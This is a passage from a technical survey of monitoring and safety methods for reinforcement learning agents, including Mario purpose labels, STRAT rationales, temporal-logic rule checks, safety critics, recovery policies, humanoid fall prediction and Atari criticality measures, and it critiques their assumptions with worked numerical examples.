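| World 2 | No | 74% → 56% | 10% → 19% |
| World 3 | Yes | 35% → 22% | 28% → 45% |
| World 4 | Yes | 56% → 35% | 7% → 28% |
| World 5 | Yes | 47% → 28% | 15% → 35% |
| World 6 | Yes | 49% → 27% | 9% → 29% |
| World 7 | Yes | 62% → 30% | 12% → 37% |
| World 8 | No, but close | 57% → 30% | 9% → 33% |

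The Breakout share fell and the Hovering share rose on all eight maps, while the other two labels showed no clear trend. This is the best-supported result in the paper. Guo and colleagues propose using the shares to estimate how much an agent is exploring. That could work for comparing versions of one agent on one map, but not across maps, because the World 3 agent without added randomness has the same Breakout share (35%) as the World 4 agent with the most.

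The names are also doubtful, because progress that occurs in 81% of an agent's actions isn't notable. In this game, moving right earns a reward and scrolls the screen, so plain running will often be high in both gain and state change. "Breakout" then mostly means that Mario is running right as usual, and "Hovering" that he is not. Random button presses make him stop and bump into things, which would produce the trend in the table without any change in purpose.

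### When the label shares settle

During training, the share of each label in the pool eventually levelled off on most maps. Guo and colleagues give a theorem to explain this, but its printed limit is wrong. Let F(x) be the probability that the gain is at most x, and let μ be the mean gain. The theorem puts the limiting share of high-gain labels at F(μ). But the gain counts as high when it is at or above the mean, so the limit should be

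1 − F(μ).

The proof goes wrong at the start, where it treats the proportion of values at or below the mean as the probability that a value is at or above it. These are equal only when half of the values lie on each side of the mean. Suppose nine actions in ten have a gain of 2 and the tenth has a gain of −13. The mean is 0.5, so 90% of the actions should get the high label, but the printed formula gives 10%. World 1 looks somewhat similar, since the trained reasoner gave 90% of the actions there a high-gain label (Breakout or Self-improvement).

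The correction does not affect the claim that the shares converge, because the same argument works with 1 − F in place of F. The formula for the four labels needs the same change. With subscripts G for gain and S for state change, the limiting share of Breakout becomes

(1 − F_G(μ_G)) × (1 − F_S(μ_S)).

Multiplying the two factors also assumes that gain and state change are independent, which is doubtful in a game where moving right increases both. On World 7, the reasoner labelled 72% of actions as high in gain and 78% as high in state change. If the two were independent, 56% of actions would be Breakout, but 62% were.

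The theorem assumes that the distributions of gain and state change settle down, so in effect it shows that a settled agent produces settled labels. Those labels may still be wrong, since a critic with stable errors would also lead to stable shares. Guo and colleagues do find a practical use for convergence. On World 2 the shares kept fluctuating, which they take as a sign that the agent needed more training. On World 8 the shares levelled off although the agent kept failing, so they recommend changing the training settings instead of continuing. An engineer would also need the agent's scores to tell World 8 from the maps where training had succeeded.

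### Do rapid label changes warn of failure?

Guo and colleagues interpret rapid label changes as a sign that the agent's behaviour is becoming unstable. Their evidence is the one failed episode mentioned earlier, and they give no detection rate or false-alarm rate. The agents had also been trained to act unusually randomly, which makes failure more likely and may cause more label changes even when nothing is wrong.

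The idea is plausible because an agent that alternates between running, stopping and turning back may have reached a situation it cannot handle. But a competent agent will also alternate between jumping and waiting in a difficult stretch with several enemies. A label can also change while the behaviour stays the same, if the gain is close to the pool average and a small change moves it across.

The normal rate of switching between labels could vary considerably from map to map. If labels came in random order, the chance that two neighbouring labels differ would be 1 minus the sum of the squared label shares. With the published shares, measured without added randomness, this comes to 33% on World 1, 43% on World 2 and 73% on World 3. Real labels probably persist for several steps, so the true rates would be lower. But the agent completes World 3, where switching should be most common, and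 struggles on World 2, so a single alarm threshold for all maps would probably raise many false alarms on World 3.

A proper test would use one trained policy on one map where it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Because the policy picks its actions at random, repeated runs will produce both outcomes. If the test combined maps, Worlds 2 and 8 would supply most of the failures, and any signal that identified the map would seem to predict failure. The researcher would record perhaps a thousand runs and, at each step, count the label changes in the latest 20 actions.

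The natural baseline is the fall in the critic's value estimate over the same 20 actions, which requires no extra computation. The researcher would use separate successful runs to set both alarms to the same false-alarm rate, say 5%, and compare how many failures each one detects in time. Podolinsky and colleagues require a robot monitor's alarm to come no later than the failure, and the same rule would exclude label changes caused by Mario's death. A stricter version would also estimate when death became unavoidable, by saving the game at each step and searching for a continuation in which Mario survives.

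If a fall in the critic's value estimate catches as many failures as the label changes do, the reasoner adds nothing as an alarm. This is quite possible because the gain half of each label is a coarse version of that estimate. Any advantage would have to come from the state change or from combining it with the gain. A useful further test would put both signals into one predictor to see whether the label changes improve it. The researcher should also repeat the comparison on agents trained with the usual, lower bonus for randomness.

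Nobody seems to have run such a test. Guo's dissertation, *Transparent AI Enhancements in Human Language and Agent Actions*, added to George Washington University's online archive in April 2025, repeats the early-warning claim in its abstract. There appears to have been no independent replication by late 2026. Robotics researchers have developed related signals. For example, *ReAP* (2026) mentions a monitor called SENTINEL that combines uncertainty about the robot's actions with progress reports from a vision-language model.

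### Training an agent to describe its situation

The four purposes leave out most of what an operator would want to know, such as where the agent is and what it is trying to reach. In *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) trained agents to report such information at every step. Their method, STRAT, adds an output to the agent's network that fills in a five-line template. The lines give the agent's position and direction, its goal, its current subgoal, its last action and whether that action brought it closer, and the object it is carrying.

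The agents move in a 9 by 9 grid and observe only a 5 by 5 window in front of them. A task might be to put one object beside another, after first making one of the two by bringing other objects into contact. The agent is not told the goal or the rules for making objects. It gets a single reward at the end if it succeeds, and the reward is smaller the longer it takes.

The simulator supplies the correct text during training. It has access to the position, the goal and the rules, and it finds the subgoals by working backwards from the goal. The word for progress comes instead from the agent's own critic. It is "closer" if V(s′) − V(s) is greater than 0.00001, "farther" if the difference is below −0.00001, and "same" otherwise. This threshold is tiny for a task with rewards of up to 1, so small errors in the critic could easily turn "closer" into "farther".

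Unlike the reasoner, STRAT is an auxiliary task, because its text output shares internal features with the policy and the critic. After training, an operator can read the text output to monitor the agent, or switch that output off without affecting the agent's actions.

Nasir and colleagues compared STRAT with the same agent trained without the text, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They used 60 tasks in four groups of 15 and repeated each training run with 10 random seeds. Both agents did well on the easiest group, where the target object is already on the grid. STRAT did better on all 15 tasks in the next group, where the agent has to make the object and then reach or hold it. In the third group, where the agent has to make an object and place two things side by side, STRAT did better on 40% of the tasks and neither agent solved the rest. Neither solved the hardest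 group, which requires lining objects up along the way.

The progress word was not essential to this gain. On one task from the second group, the agent still did well when the text left out the line about its last action, and also when the text gave only that line and the agent's position. Text describing only the goal and subgoal helped little, with an average return of around 0.1. On another task in the group, the agent did somewhat worse on average with the full text than with the first two shortened versions.

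Labelling progress by distance to the target worked about as well as using the critic, and sometimes better. For a monitor, shortest-path distance would be safer where the layout is known, because it would not depend on the critic's estimates. If the critic wrongly assigns a high value to a dead end, an agent trained on the critic's labels will learn to report that it is getting closer to the target as it walks into the dead end.

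The researchers call the text a readable account of what the agent believes, but they do not report how often it is correct. Overall accuracy could be misleading, because only 24 of the text's 90 words and symbols vary, and a module that learned only the fixed template would get 73% of the text right. A useful evaluation would score each varying part separately and, in particular, score the progress word on runs that go wrong.

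During training with STRAT, it became steadily easier to use probes on the agent's features to determine whether the target was in view and which subgoal the agent had reached. With plain PPO, neither became easier. The subgoal result is unsurprising, since STRAT trains the network to output subgoals. The result for target visibility is more interesting, because the text has no line for it. However, an agent that never learns to solve a task may never need this information, so part of the difference could come from STRAT's greater success.

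These tasks have no penalty for causing harm, so a run can fail only by not finishing the task. The text might help an operator notice an agent that is stuck on a subgoal or has the wrong goal, but Nasir and colleagues did not test this.

### Checking progress against written rules

A developer who knows what the agent is supposed to do can write it down as rules and have a program check them. *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules* (2023) introduced this idea, called rule status assessment, and *Pointwise-in-Time Diagnostics for Reinforcement Learning During Training and Runtime* (Brindise, Posada-Moreno and colleagues, 2024) first applied it to reinforcement learning. The checking involves no learned model, although recognising relevant facts, such as "has the key", may require one when the agent works from images.

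The rules use linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with words for time. G means "always", F means "eventually", and an arrow means "if … then". The rule

G(key → F open_door)

requires that whenever the agent reaches the key, it opens the door then or later. At each step of a recorded run, the program gives the rule one of four statuses. A rule is active while what happens can still matter to it, satisfied at the last step of such a period, and inactive when the rule holds but nothing more depends on it at that moment. It is violated if the run breaks it. In one example from the 2023 paper, a rule holds throughout the run but takes effect only at step 2, when the agent gets muddy, and releases at step 5, when the agent wipes itself off.

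Brindise and colleagues used this to follow an agent's training in a small treasure hunt. The agent earned 50 points for collecting a key, 50 for opening a door and 100 for reaching a chest behind it. After each round of training, they ran the agent 100 times and checked when it completed each task. In a sample of 25 runs after round 20, it got the key in 21 but opened the door in only one. After round 40, it opened the door in 11 of 25 runs, in seven of them within ten steps of getting the key. The average reward curve also shows improvement, but not that the agent was getting stuck between the key and the door.

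After round 32, the agent reached the chest earlier on average than it opened the door, although the door comes first. This happened because only two of the 100 runs reached the chest, both fairly quickly, while the average for the door included many slow runs. Average progress times can mislead in this way whenever they leave out runs that never reached the step being timed.

The second test used an agent that plays Minecraft, whose training was based on imitating online videos. The researchers wrote five rules and queried a 3,400-step recording at five points. At step 600, the program showed that the agent had obtained a wooden pickaxe at step 592 and had a stick for a stone pickaxe but no cobblestone. Four of the rules described how the game works, such as needing a wooden pickaxe to get cobblestone. The agent cannot break these rules, so they track its progress but do not test whether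 it behaves safely.

Brindise and colleagues describe their method as explaining an agent at runtime, but it needs the complete run. At step 1,000, for example, the agent had found neither iron ore nor coal, and the program listed the rule "eventually collect iron ore or coal" as active. By the definition of "active", it could do so only because the agent finds one of them later in the recording. During live play, the program would have to leave the rule undecided, which is when an operator would most like to know whether the agent will succeed. Queries took 2.45 seconds on average, or about 49 steps at Minecraft's normal speed. The researchers acknowledge the need for complete runs and have not yet studied whether the output helps users.

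Another drawback of the violated status for a monitor is that it depends on the whole run. If an agent breaks a rule at step 80, the program marks the rule as violated at step 1 too. Finding when the agent broke the rule requires further queries about parts of the rule or later sections of the run.

Some rules can still be checked while the agent is running. A program can detect a broken rule against toppling a block as soon as the block falls, but by then the harm has happened. A rule about an earlier step would give more warning. In one of the paper's examples, a delivery drone with a low battery must go to the charging station before it collects or deposits anything else. If it picks up a sample first, it breaks the rule while it may still have enough charge to get back. Someone must foresee the danger to write such a rule, but the rule needs no examples of failure and does not depend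 on the agent's critic.

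## Estimating the chance of failure and avoiding it

A developer can use a model instead of handwritten rules to estimate, from the agent's own experience, how likely an action is to end in success or failure. Reinforcement learning researchers have mostly used these estimates to change what the agent does next.

### A robot's chance of success

A Q-value means little to anyone who doesn't know the reward. In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) proposed that robots justify an action by the chance that it leads to completing the task, and compared three ways of computing that chance. In their main test, a simulated robot learned by reinforcement learning to cross a floor of six rooms and reach a table. The four rooms on the way had exits, and leaving through one ended the attempt. The robot earned 1 for reaching the table and −1 for leaving, with a discount factor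 of 0.9.

The memory-based method simply counts:

P(s,a) = T_s / T_t,

where T_t is the number of times the robot has taken action a in state s, and T_s is how many of those were in attempts that ended at the table. After 50 attempts, this gave 48% for going left from the first room, 70% for going right and 64% for staying put. The count gives attempts from early training, when the robot often left through an exit, the same weight as recent ones, so it tends to understate how well the current policy does. It also requires a record of every step, which is impractical when the states are camera images.

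The learned method updates an estimate after each step, much as the agent updates its Q-values:

P(s,a) ← P(s,a) + α[φ + P(s′,a′) − P(s,a)].

Here φ is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, and α is the learning rate, 0.3 in this test. If the current estimate is 0.5 and the estimate for the next step is 0.8, the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.59. There is no discount, so success counts the same however many steps away it is.

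The introspective method needs no extra memory because it converts the Q-value directly. If a reward R is certain to arrive after n more steps, then Q = Rγⁿ, so the logarithm of Q/R reveals the distance n. Cruz and colleagues rescaled this logarithm to look like a probability:

P = (1 − σ)(½ log₁₀(Q/R) + 1),

where σ is the known chance that a move goes astray. They set results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. The trouble is that a distance is not a chance. The table applies the formula to some invented cases with σ = 0.

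| Situation | Q/R | Actual chance of success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain success after 2 more moves | 0.81 | 100% | 95% |
| Certain success after 22 more moves | 0.10 | 100% | 50% |
| On the next move, 75% table and 25% exit | 0.45 | 75% | 83% |
| On the next move, 50% table and 50% exit | 0 | 50% | 0% |

A robot that can't fail but is far from its goal gets a lower score than one with a one-in-four chance of failing imminently.

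The room test was unlikely to reveal this because the table is only about three moves from the first room, so the discount has little effect. The introspective values stayed close to the memory-based ones, with a mean squared error below 0.01. The learned values were slightly further from them, at 0.011 to 0.018, but the memory-based count is a doubtful standard because it lags.

The problem is more serious in the second task, where a simulated arm sorts six objects in at least 18 steps. The introspective method gave a 59% chance of success for grabbing an object first and 38% for moving left. Because of the discount, it would also give 59% for a single reward that was certain to arrive 18 steps later. The robot earned some of its reward along the way, so its score reflects more than the distance to the goal, but Cruz and colleagues did not check the score against the share of attempts that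 succeeded. Anyone who wants to show users a percentage should learn it without a discount and check it against the success rate in recent attempts.

### The safety critic's recursion

A safety critic is a model that estimates discounted risk, one of the six targets described earlier, from a state and an action. Discounted risk is the expected value of gᵀ, where g is the discount factor and T is the number of steps until the first violation.

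Let c be 1 if the current state is a violation and 0 otherwise. If c is 1, then T is 0 and the score is 1. If c is 0, the violation is one step further from the current state than from the next one, so the score is g times the expected score there. Together, these two cases give

Q_risk(s,a) = c + g(1 − c) E[Q_risk(s′,a′)],

where E averages over the possible next states and the actions that the policy takes in them. The factor (1 − c) stops the sum at the first violation, which also ends the run.

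For example, a four-legged robot can walk, stumble, topple and hit the ground. With g set to 0.8, you can fill in the scores by working backwards from when it hits the ground.

| State | What happens next | Q_risk | Actual chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the ground | The run ends | 1 | 100% |
| Toppling | It hits the ground | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 100% |
| Stumbling | Half the time it topples; otherwise it finishes safely | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 50% |
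| Walking | A quarter of the time it stumbles; otherwise it finishes safely | 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.064 | 12.5% |

In practice nobody knows these transition probabilities, so a network learns the scores from recorded steps by reducing the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. A single recorded step from stumbling to toppling is enough to raise the score for stumbling, even if the recording stops before the robot lands.

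The table also shows why the score is not a plain probability. With g = 0.8, a certain crash ten steps ahead scores 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11, about the same as a 13% chance of crashing on the next step. An operator who sees 0.11 can't tell which case it is, although the first robot needs help and the second will probably be fine. An alarm threshold of 0.2 would warn of a certain crash only seven steps ahead, which would have been too late in the block-lifting task.

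Setting g to 1 would turn the score into the actual chance of a violation, but a g that high can make the score less useful in practice. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) plots its critic's scores around the obstacles in simulated mazes. Raising g gave earlier warning, but raising it too far spread high scores across so much of the maze that safe and unsafe places became hard to tell apart.

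*EigenSafe* (2025) objects that learned safety critics usually output substitute values that need not match the probability of staying safe. The objection covers the safety values of reachability analysis, which measure a margin rather than a probability. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares discounted estimates with the true probability of reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states. Discounting makes the probability of success look too low, as in the sorting task above, and a correction factor considerably reduces this pessimism. Discounting a probability of failure also lowers it, which makes distant dangers seem less likely than they are.

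### Teaching the agent to keep its distance

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) was an early example of using predicted danger as a penalty during training. It studied deep Q-networks, agents that estimate Q-values with a neural network and usually take the action with the highest one. As such an agent improves, catastrophes disappear from its recent experience. The network can then stop assigning low values to the actions that lead to them, and the agent starts taking those actions again.

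In the simplest example, a player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands but falls off if it goes too far. The network soon learned to avoid the edge, but after further training its policy collapsed into always walking uphill.

Lipton and colleagues added a classifier F(s) that predicts whether a catastrophe will occur within k steps. It is trained on two stores of past states, one for states shortly before a catastrophe and one for the rest. Because catastrophes are rare, the first store can keep all its examples. Each batch used to train F draws equally from the two stores, so F overstates the danger in the same way as a contrastive risk predictor trained on equal numbers of unsafe and random pairs. When training the agent, the method subtracts λF(s′) from the agent's target value, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

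On the hill, every agent with the penalty stopped falling within 14 runs. In the Atari game Asteroids, agents with the penalty earned more reward and died less often. In Seaquest, they earned more but died about as often as without it, so a penalty on danger does not always reduce danger. An agent may accept the penalty if the reward is high enough.

The choice of k mattered most in Cart-Pole, where the agent moves a cart to balance a pole. With k = 5, some agents kept failing. Their classifiers raised the danger score only in the last five moves before each catastrophe, too late to correct the pole. Lipton and colleagues increased k to 20. They noticed that F often took values between 0.1 and 0.5 in the more successful runs. These intermediate values may have given the agent a gradual rise in the score to move away from, rather than the sudden rise in the failing runs.

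The penalty could also make the agent too cautious. Lipton and colleagues proved that, with rewards between 0 and 1 and an accurate classifier, the average reward falls by at most λε, where ε bounds how often the best policy enters the danger zone. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. The loss can be larger when the task requires working close to danger, as when an arm has to reach between two blocks without toppling them.

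### Rejecting risky actions

A penalty changes the agent's behavior only gradually, as it learns. In 2020 several groups instead used a safety critic to check each action before the agent took it. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced SQRL, which draws several candidate actions from the policy and discards any whose risk score is above a threshold. Suppose four actions have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and risk scores of 0.30, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.10. With a threshold of 0.05, only the second and third pass, and the agent picks between them with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If no action passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest risk score.

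The critic first learns in a setting where failures are acceptable, such as a simulator or a slow-moving robot. The agent then learns a harder task with the filter switched on. The researchers tested this on three simulated tasks:

- An agent had to reach a goal past two lava pits, with random errors in its movements. It fell in about 1% of the time while learning.
- A four-legged robot that had learned to run at 0.3 metres per second had to speed up to 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time during this training, while an agent without the filter fell about three times as often.
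- A five-fingered hand had to turn a cube further than before. It dropped the cube less than with any other method, but an agent without the filter became better at the turning itself.

The threshold controlled how cautious the agent was. In the first task, the agent took the long way around the lava at a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the narrow bridge between the pits at 0.2.

Srinivasan and colleagues also proved that the filter keeps the discounted chance of failure below the threshold. The proof assumes that the critic is exact and that its training data cover every state and action the agent will meet later. It also assumes that every state that is not yet a failure has an action leading to another such state. This assumption alone does not exclude a robot that is already toppling, because the robot may still be in the air in its next state. The guarantee requires an acceptable action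 at every step, but once failure is unavoidable, every action should have a high score. The filter must therefore act early enough to keep the agent out of such states.

Real critics make errors, and choosing actions by their scores favours actions whose risk they underestimate. Suppose ten candidate actions all have a true risk of 0.30, and the critic's errors range from −0.15 to +0.15. With a threshold of 0.2, the filter should reject all ten, but it will accept the one that the critic scores at 0.15. Training can also push the policy towards actions whose risk the critic underestimates.

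Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, dealt with this by overestimating risk on purpose. They added a term to the critic's training loss:

α × (mean score of recorded actions − mean score of actions the current policy would choose).

Reducing this term raises the scores of the actions the policy prefers and lowers the scores of actions recorded in the data. The two effects roughly cancel when the policy chooses actions already in the data, but the score of a new action stays too high until further experience lowers it.

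The method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task rewards. The five simulated tasks included driving around traps, pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs. Failures still occurred when the permitted failure rate was set to zero because the critic was inaccurate early in training, which is unavoidable when a critic starts with no examples of failure.

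Deliberately overestimating the chance of failure makes sense for a filter, since wrongly rejecting an action usually does less harm than a fall. But it makes the score less suitable for display to an operator, because a reading of 0.4 from such a critic could mean either a high risk or merely an unfamiliar action.

### Handing over to a recovery policy

A filter can only choose among actions that the policy proposes. If the policy is driving straight at a wall, all the actions it proposes may be unsafe. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a second policy, the recovery policy, solely to reduce the safety critic's score. When the main policy proposes an action with a score above the threshold, the recovery policy takes over for that step.

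The main policy still has to learn from steps where the recovery policy replaced its action. If the main policy proposes "forward" and the recovery policy moves the robot back, the method records the result as a consequence of proposing "forward". The main policy then learns that driving at walls does not make progress. Without this relabelling, the main policy rarely completed the task.

Before the agent trained on the task, the researchers gave the critic a set of deliberate violations. In the mazes, for example, they steered the agent towards the nearest obstacle. Leaving out this stage greatly reduced performance. For a task where an arm pulls one block from among others, they used 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 were enough for good results.

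The measure of performance was the number of completed tasks per violation, with 1 added to each count. On six simulated tasks, this ratio was 2 to 20 times as high as for the next best method. On a real surgical robot, which had to move its tip to a target without touching obstacles, it was about three times as high. In the block tasks, a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model of the robot's surroundings did much better than one that reacted directly.

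In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had raised the alarm but the recovery policy could not prevent the harm. The researchers find this encouraging because the same alarm could call a human supervisor. However, some of these violations may already have been unavoidable at the handover. Logging the time between handover and violation would help show whether the critic raised the alarm too late or the recovery policy was weak.

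The main and recovery policies can also work against each other. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) describes a simulated robot with an obstacle between it and its target. The main policy moves the robot forward and the recovery policy moves it back, so it goes back and forth at the edge of the risky zone. This could happen even after both policies had finished learning.

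Their remedy was an extra reward for agreeing with the recovery policy in risky states:

b = α f(Q_risk) (a · a_rec).

The function f rises from 0 to 1 with the risk, and the product a · a_rec is positive when the main policy's action points the same way as the recovery action. When the risk is low, b is close to zero and the agent can concentrate on its task. Wang and colleagues tried two shapes for f. After training, they switched off the recovery policy to see what the main policy had learned. The table gives averages over ten runs. Cost is the number of steps spent in unsafe states.

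| Training method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 22.1 | 15.8 |
| Recovery policy | 23.7 | 8.0 |
| Recovery policy and extra reward, first shape | 22.2 | 4.3 |
| Recovery policy and extra reward, second shape | 22.6 | 5.8 |

The extra reward cut the cost by between a quarter and a half but slightly lowered the task reward. When Wang and colleagues used the extra reward without handovers, the agent became safer only gradually, so they kept the recovery policy during training. These results come from one simulated navigation task, but the shuttling could affect any monitor that hands control back and forth.

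### Predicting falls in legged robots

Recent work on legged robots often trains a predictor on labelled runs to predict failure within a fixed time, without using the recursion. It also describes more specifically how to respond to a warning.

*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fall predictor for the Unitree G1, a full-scale humanoid robot. Once it predicts that a fall is unavoidable, a second policy takes control and makes the robot land with less damage. An alarm that comes too late to prevent a failure can therefore still be useful if there is already a way to reduce the harm.

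The predictor is a small recurrent network that reads the robot's tilt, rotation and joint movements in under half a millisecond. To generate training data, the researchers disturbed a trained walking controller in simulation with sensor noise, pushes, slips, trips, delays and altered physical properties. They combined up to three of these disturbances per run and collected 81,920 runs that ended in falls.

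The first two-thirds of each run are labelled safe and the last 100 milliseconds before impact are labelled falling. Training ignores everything in between because nobody can say exactly when a wobble becomes a fall. Ahmed and colleagues left out doubtful steps in a similar way. The safe part includes wobbles from which the robot recovered, which teaches the predictor not to react to every stumble. In a very short run, however, a push at the start could make the fall inevitable during the part labelled safe.

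The landing policy was trained by reinforcement learning, with penalties for impact forces and overloaded joints. The contact penalty weights the head and hands at 1,000, the shins and shoulders at 1, and the torso and thighs at 0.5. Compared with unprotected falls, the policy lowered peak contact forces by 68.3% and peak joint torques by 78.4%, and it avoided 99.3% of collisions involving vulnerable parts.

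False alarms matter here because each one makes a robot that could have kept walking drop to the ground. Meng and colleagues report a false-positive rate below 0.1%. How good that is depends on whether it is measured per run or per reading. One false alarm in 1,000 runs would be excellent, but at 50 readings per second, one in 1,000 readings would mean a needless fall about every 20 seconds.

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, aim to prevent a simulated four-legged robot from falling. Their critic estimates the chance that the robot will stay up for the next H steps. They train several copies of the critic and average their estimates, emphasising the lowest. If five copies estimate the chance at 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the plain average is 0.79, while the average of the lowest two is 0.6.

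The critic's raw output h is higher in safer states, and a safety filter limits how fast it may fall:

h(next) ≥ h(now) − η(h(now) − m),

where m is a safety margin and η a small fraction. With m = 1 and η = 0.1, a robot at h = 3 may drop to 2.8 in one step, but a robot already at the margin may not drop at all. If the proposed action breaks this limit, the filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies it. A single formula gives the correction, so the robot does not have to search for a safe action at every step. The filter is active during training too, and the policy learns to propose actions that need little correction. This addresses the conflict that Wang and colleagues observed between the main and recovery policies.

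The method reduced catastrophic failures under noisy actions, pushes and changes of terrain, while keeping rewards competitive with standard PPO. Longer horizons protected better against delayed failures, but they were harder to learn and could make the robot too cautious in unfamiliar conditions.

Ju and colleagues describe the critic's output as a probability of staying safe, but their training procedure distorts that probability. An example that precedes a fall by n steps gets a weight of γⁿ, because early labels are less certain. Suppose half of all visits to some state lead to a fall ten steps later, and γ is 0.9. The falls then have a weight of 0.35 against 1 for the safe runs, so the critic learns a fall probability of 0.35/1.35, or 26%, instead of 50%. Drawing a fixed share of each batch from stored failures changes the estimate further. The output can still rank states by danger,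 but it would need separate calibration to be read as a probability.

### Why the estimates go wrong

There seems to be no standard benchmark for safety critics, and most of this work reports the failures and rewards of the whole system without measuring the critic's accuracy. An exception is *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), which trains agents from fixed logs. It compares the critic's classification of each executed action with the outcome, and finds that the critic classified a non-negligible share of unsafe actions as safe. Some of these errors may be due to the policy, since a safe action can still lead to a bad outcome if the policy then chooses a poor one.

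The shortage of failures discussed earlier is a common cause of error. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *MESA* that an agent which learns from its own violations has to cause some of the harm it should learn to avoid. Ju and colleagues ease the shortage much as Lipton and colleagues did, by storing failures separately and continuing to train on them after they become rare.

Failures also remove data, because a run that ends early has no later steps. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies agents that learn to reach goals by comparing states with later states from the same run. Suppose five of ten runs along a ledge end in a fall and five reach the goal. The later states all come from the runs that reached the goal, so an agent that learns only from them will overestimate the chance of reaching the goal from the ledge. The paper corrects for the missing states using only a signal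 that the run ended in failure. In navigation and walking tasks, this improved both survival and success at reaching goals.

Another cause is a state unlike those in the training data. A legged robot with a weakened motor must still avoid the same falls, but different movements now lead to them. Luo and colleagues trained a critic to adapt quickly, using records from many simulated robots with different physical properties, then adjusted it to a new robot using 10 to 100 times less data. This cut violations by up to half compared with earlier methods. Where no such records exist, disagreement between several critics can indicate an unfamiliar state, although critics trained on the same data may all make the same mistake.

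Even a critic trained on plenty of data can be out of date, because its score describes the policy that produced the data, and that policy may have changed since. In the walking example above, a stumble scored 0.32 because the robot recovered half the time. If further training lets it recover nine times out of ten, the correct score is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.064, and the old critic overstates the risk fivefold. If the robot instead learns a faster gait from which it never recovers, the correct score is 0.64, and the old critic understates the risk by half.

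Srinivasan and colleagues avoided data from old policies because a sensible action looks dangerous if an unskilled early policy took it and failed two steps later. Wang and colleagues instead trained their critic on an agent that moved at random. In their navigation task, this worked better than training it on the recovery policy, which produced scores that rose unevenly around obstacles. A random agent's risk rises smoothly as it nears an obstacle, so it is a useful measure of closeness to danger, but a poor estimate of how often a competent agent will crash.

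The recovery policy also affects the score. Thananjeyan and colleagues train their critic on the behaviour of both policies together, so a low score may mean only that the recovery policy would take over. If an operator switches that policy off, the critic will understate the danger.

A monitor for a finished agent avoids much of this because the agent's policy no longer changes. The developer can freeze the policy, record new runs with the same filters and backup policies that will be used in deployment, and refit the critic on those runs. The developer would have to refit it after any later update to the agent.

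## Measuring how much a mistake would cost in Atari games

A safety critic estimates how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how much reward an agent would lose if it acted badly for the next few steps. In Pong, a simple table tennis game, a wrong move can lose the point when the ball is about to reach the paddle, but it hardly matters when the ball is far away, because the agent has time to correct it. Someone supervising several agents could use this measure to decide which one to watch.

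### Replaying the game with random actions

Grushin and colleagues define the true criticality of time step t as

c(t, n) = (expected return if the agent follows its policy) − (expected return if its next n actions are random).

After the n random actions, the agent follows its policy again. Criticality is measured in units of reward, so in Pong a criticality of 0.5 means very roughly an even chance of losing an extra point.

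To estimate criticality at step t, the researchers saved the game, let the agent play on normally and added up the discounted reward. They then reloaded the saved game many times, with new random actions each time, and averaged the results. If normal play earns 6.0 and four replays with random actions earn 6.0, 5.5, 2.0 and 4.5, the replays average 4.5 and the criticality is 6.0 − 4.5 = 1.5. The researchers ran at least ten replays per estimate and continued until they were 95% confident that the estimate was within 0.2 of the true value. They stopped counting reward after 459 steps because, with a discount factor of 0.99, later rewards have less than 1% of their original weight.

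The researchers considered using the variance of the return instead, but variance can rank situations wrongly. Suppose an agent has 21 possible actions. In one state, its chosen action earns 100 and every other action earns −100, so acting at random lowers the reward by about 190 on average. In another state, the rewards are evenly spaced from −100 to 100 and the agent chooses the best action, so acting at random lowers the reward by 100 on average. The variance is twice as high in the second state, although a mistake there loses about half as much reward. The researchers also rejected replacing the agent's action with the one its policy ranks lowest, because the policy may be wrong about which action is bad.

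### A proxy available at every step

Replays take far too long to run during play, so a live monitor needs a proxy, a quick measurement that tends to rise with true criticality. Grushin and colleagues used the gap between the policy's highest and lowest action scores. For an agent trained with APE-X, which learns Q-values, this is the largest Q-value minus the smallest. For an agent trained with A3C, an actor-critic method, it is the difference between the logarithms of the largest and smallest action probabilities. If these probabilities are 0.60 and 0.03, the gap is ln(0.60/0.03), or 3.0. Like a probe, this proxy takes almost no compute to run.

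Researchers had used such gaps before, for instance to choose when to attack an agent. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another use in HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that uses Q-values to pick the important scenes for a summary of an agent's behaviour.

Researchers usually test a proxy by randomising the agent's actions at the steps where the proxy is highest and measuring the drop in reward. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025), a method for explaining teams of agents, still uses this test. Grushin and colleagues object that it can miss false negatives, which are steps where the proxy is low but a mistake would lose a lot of reward. Finding these requires measuring true criticality at low proxy values too.

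### Looking up a safety margin

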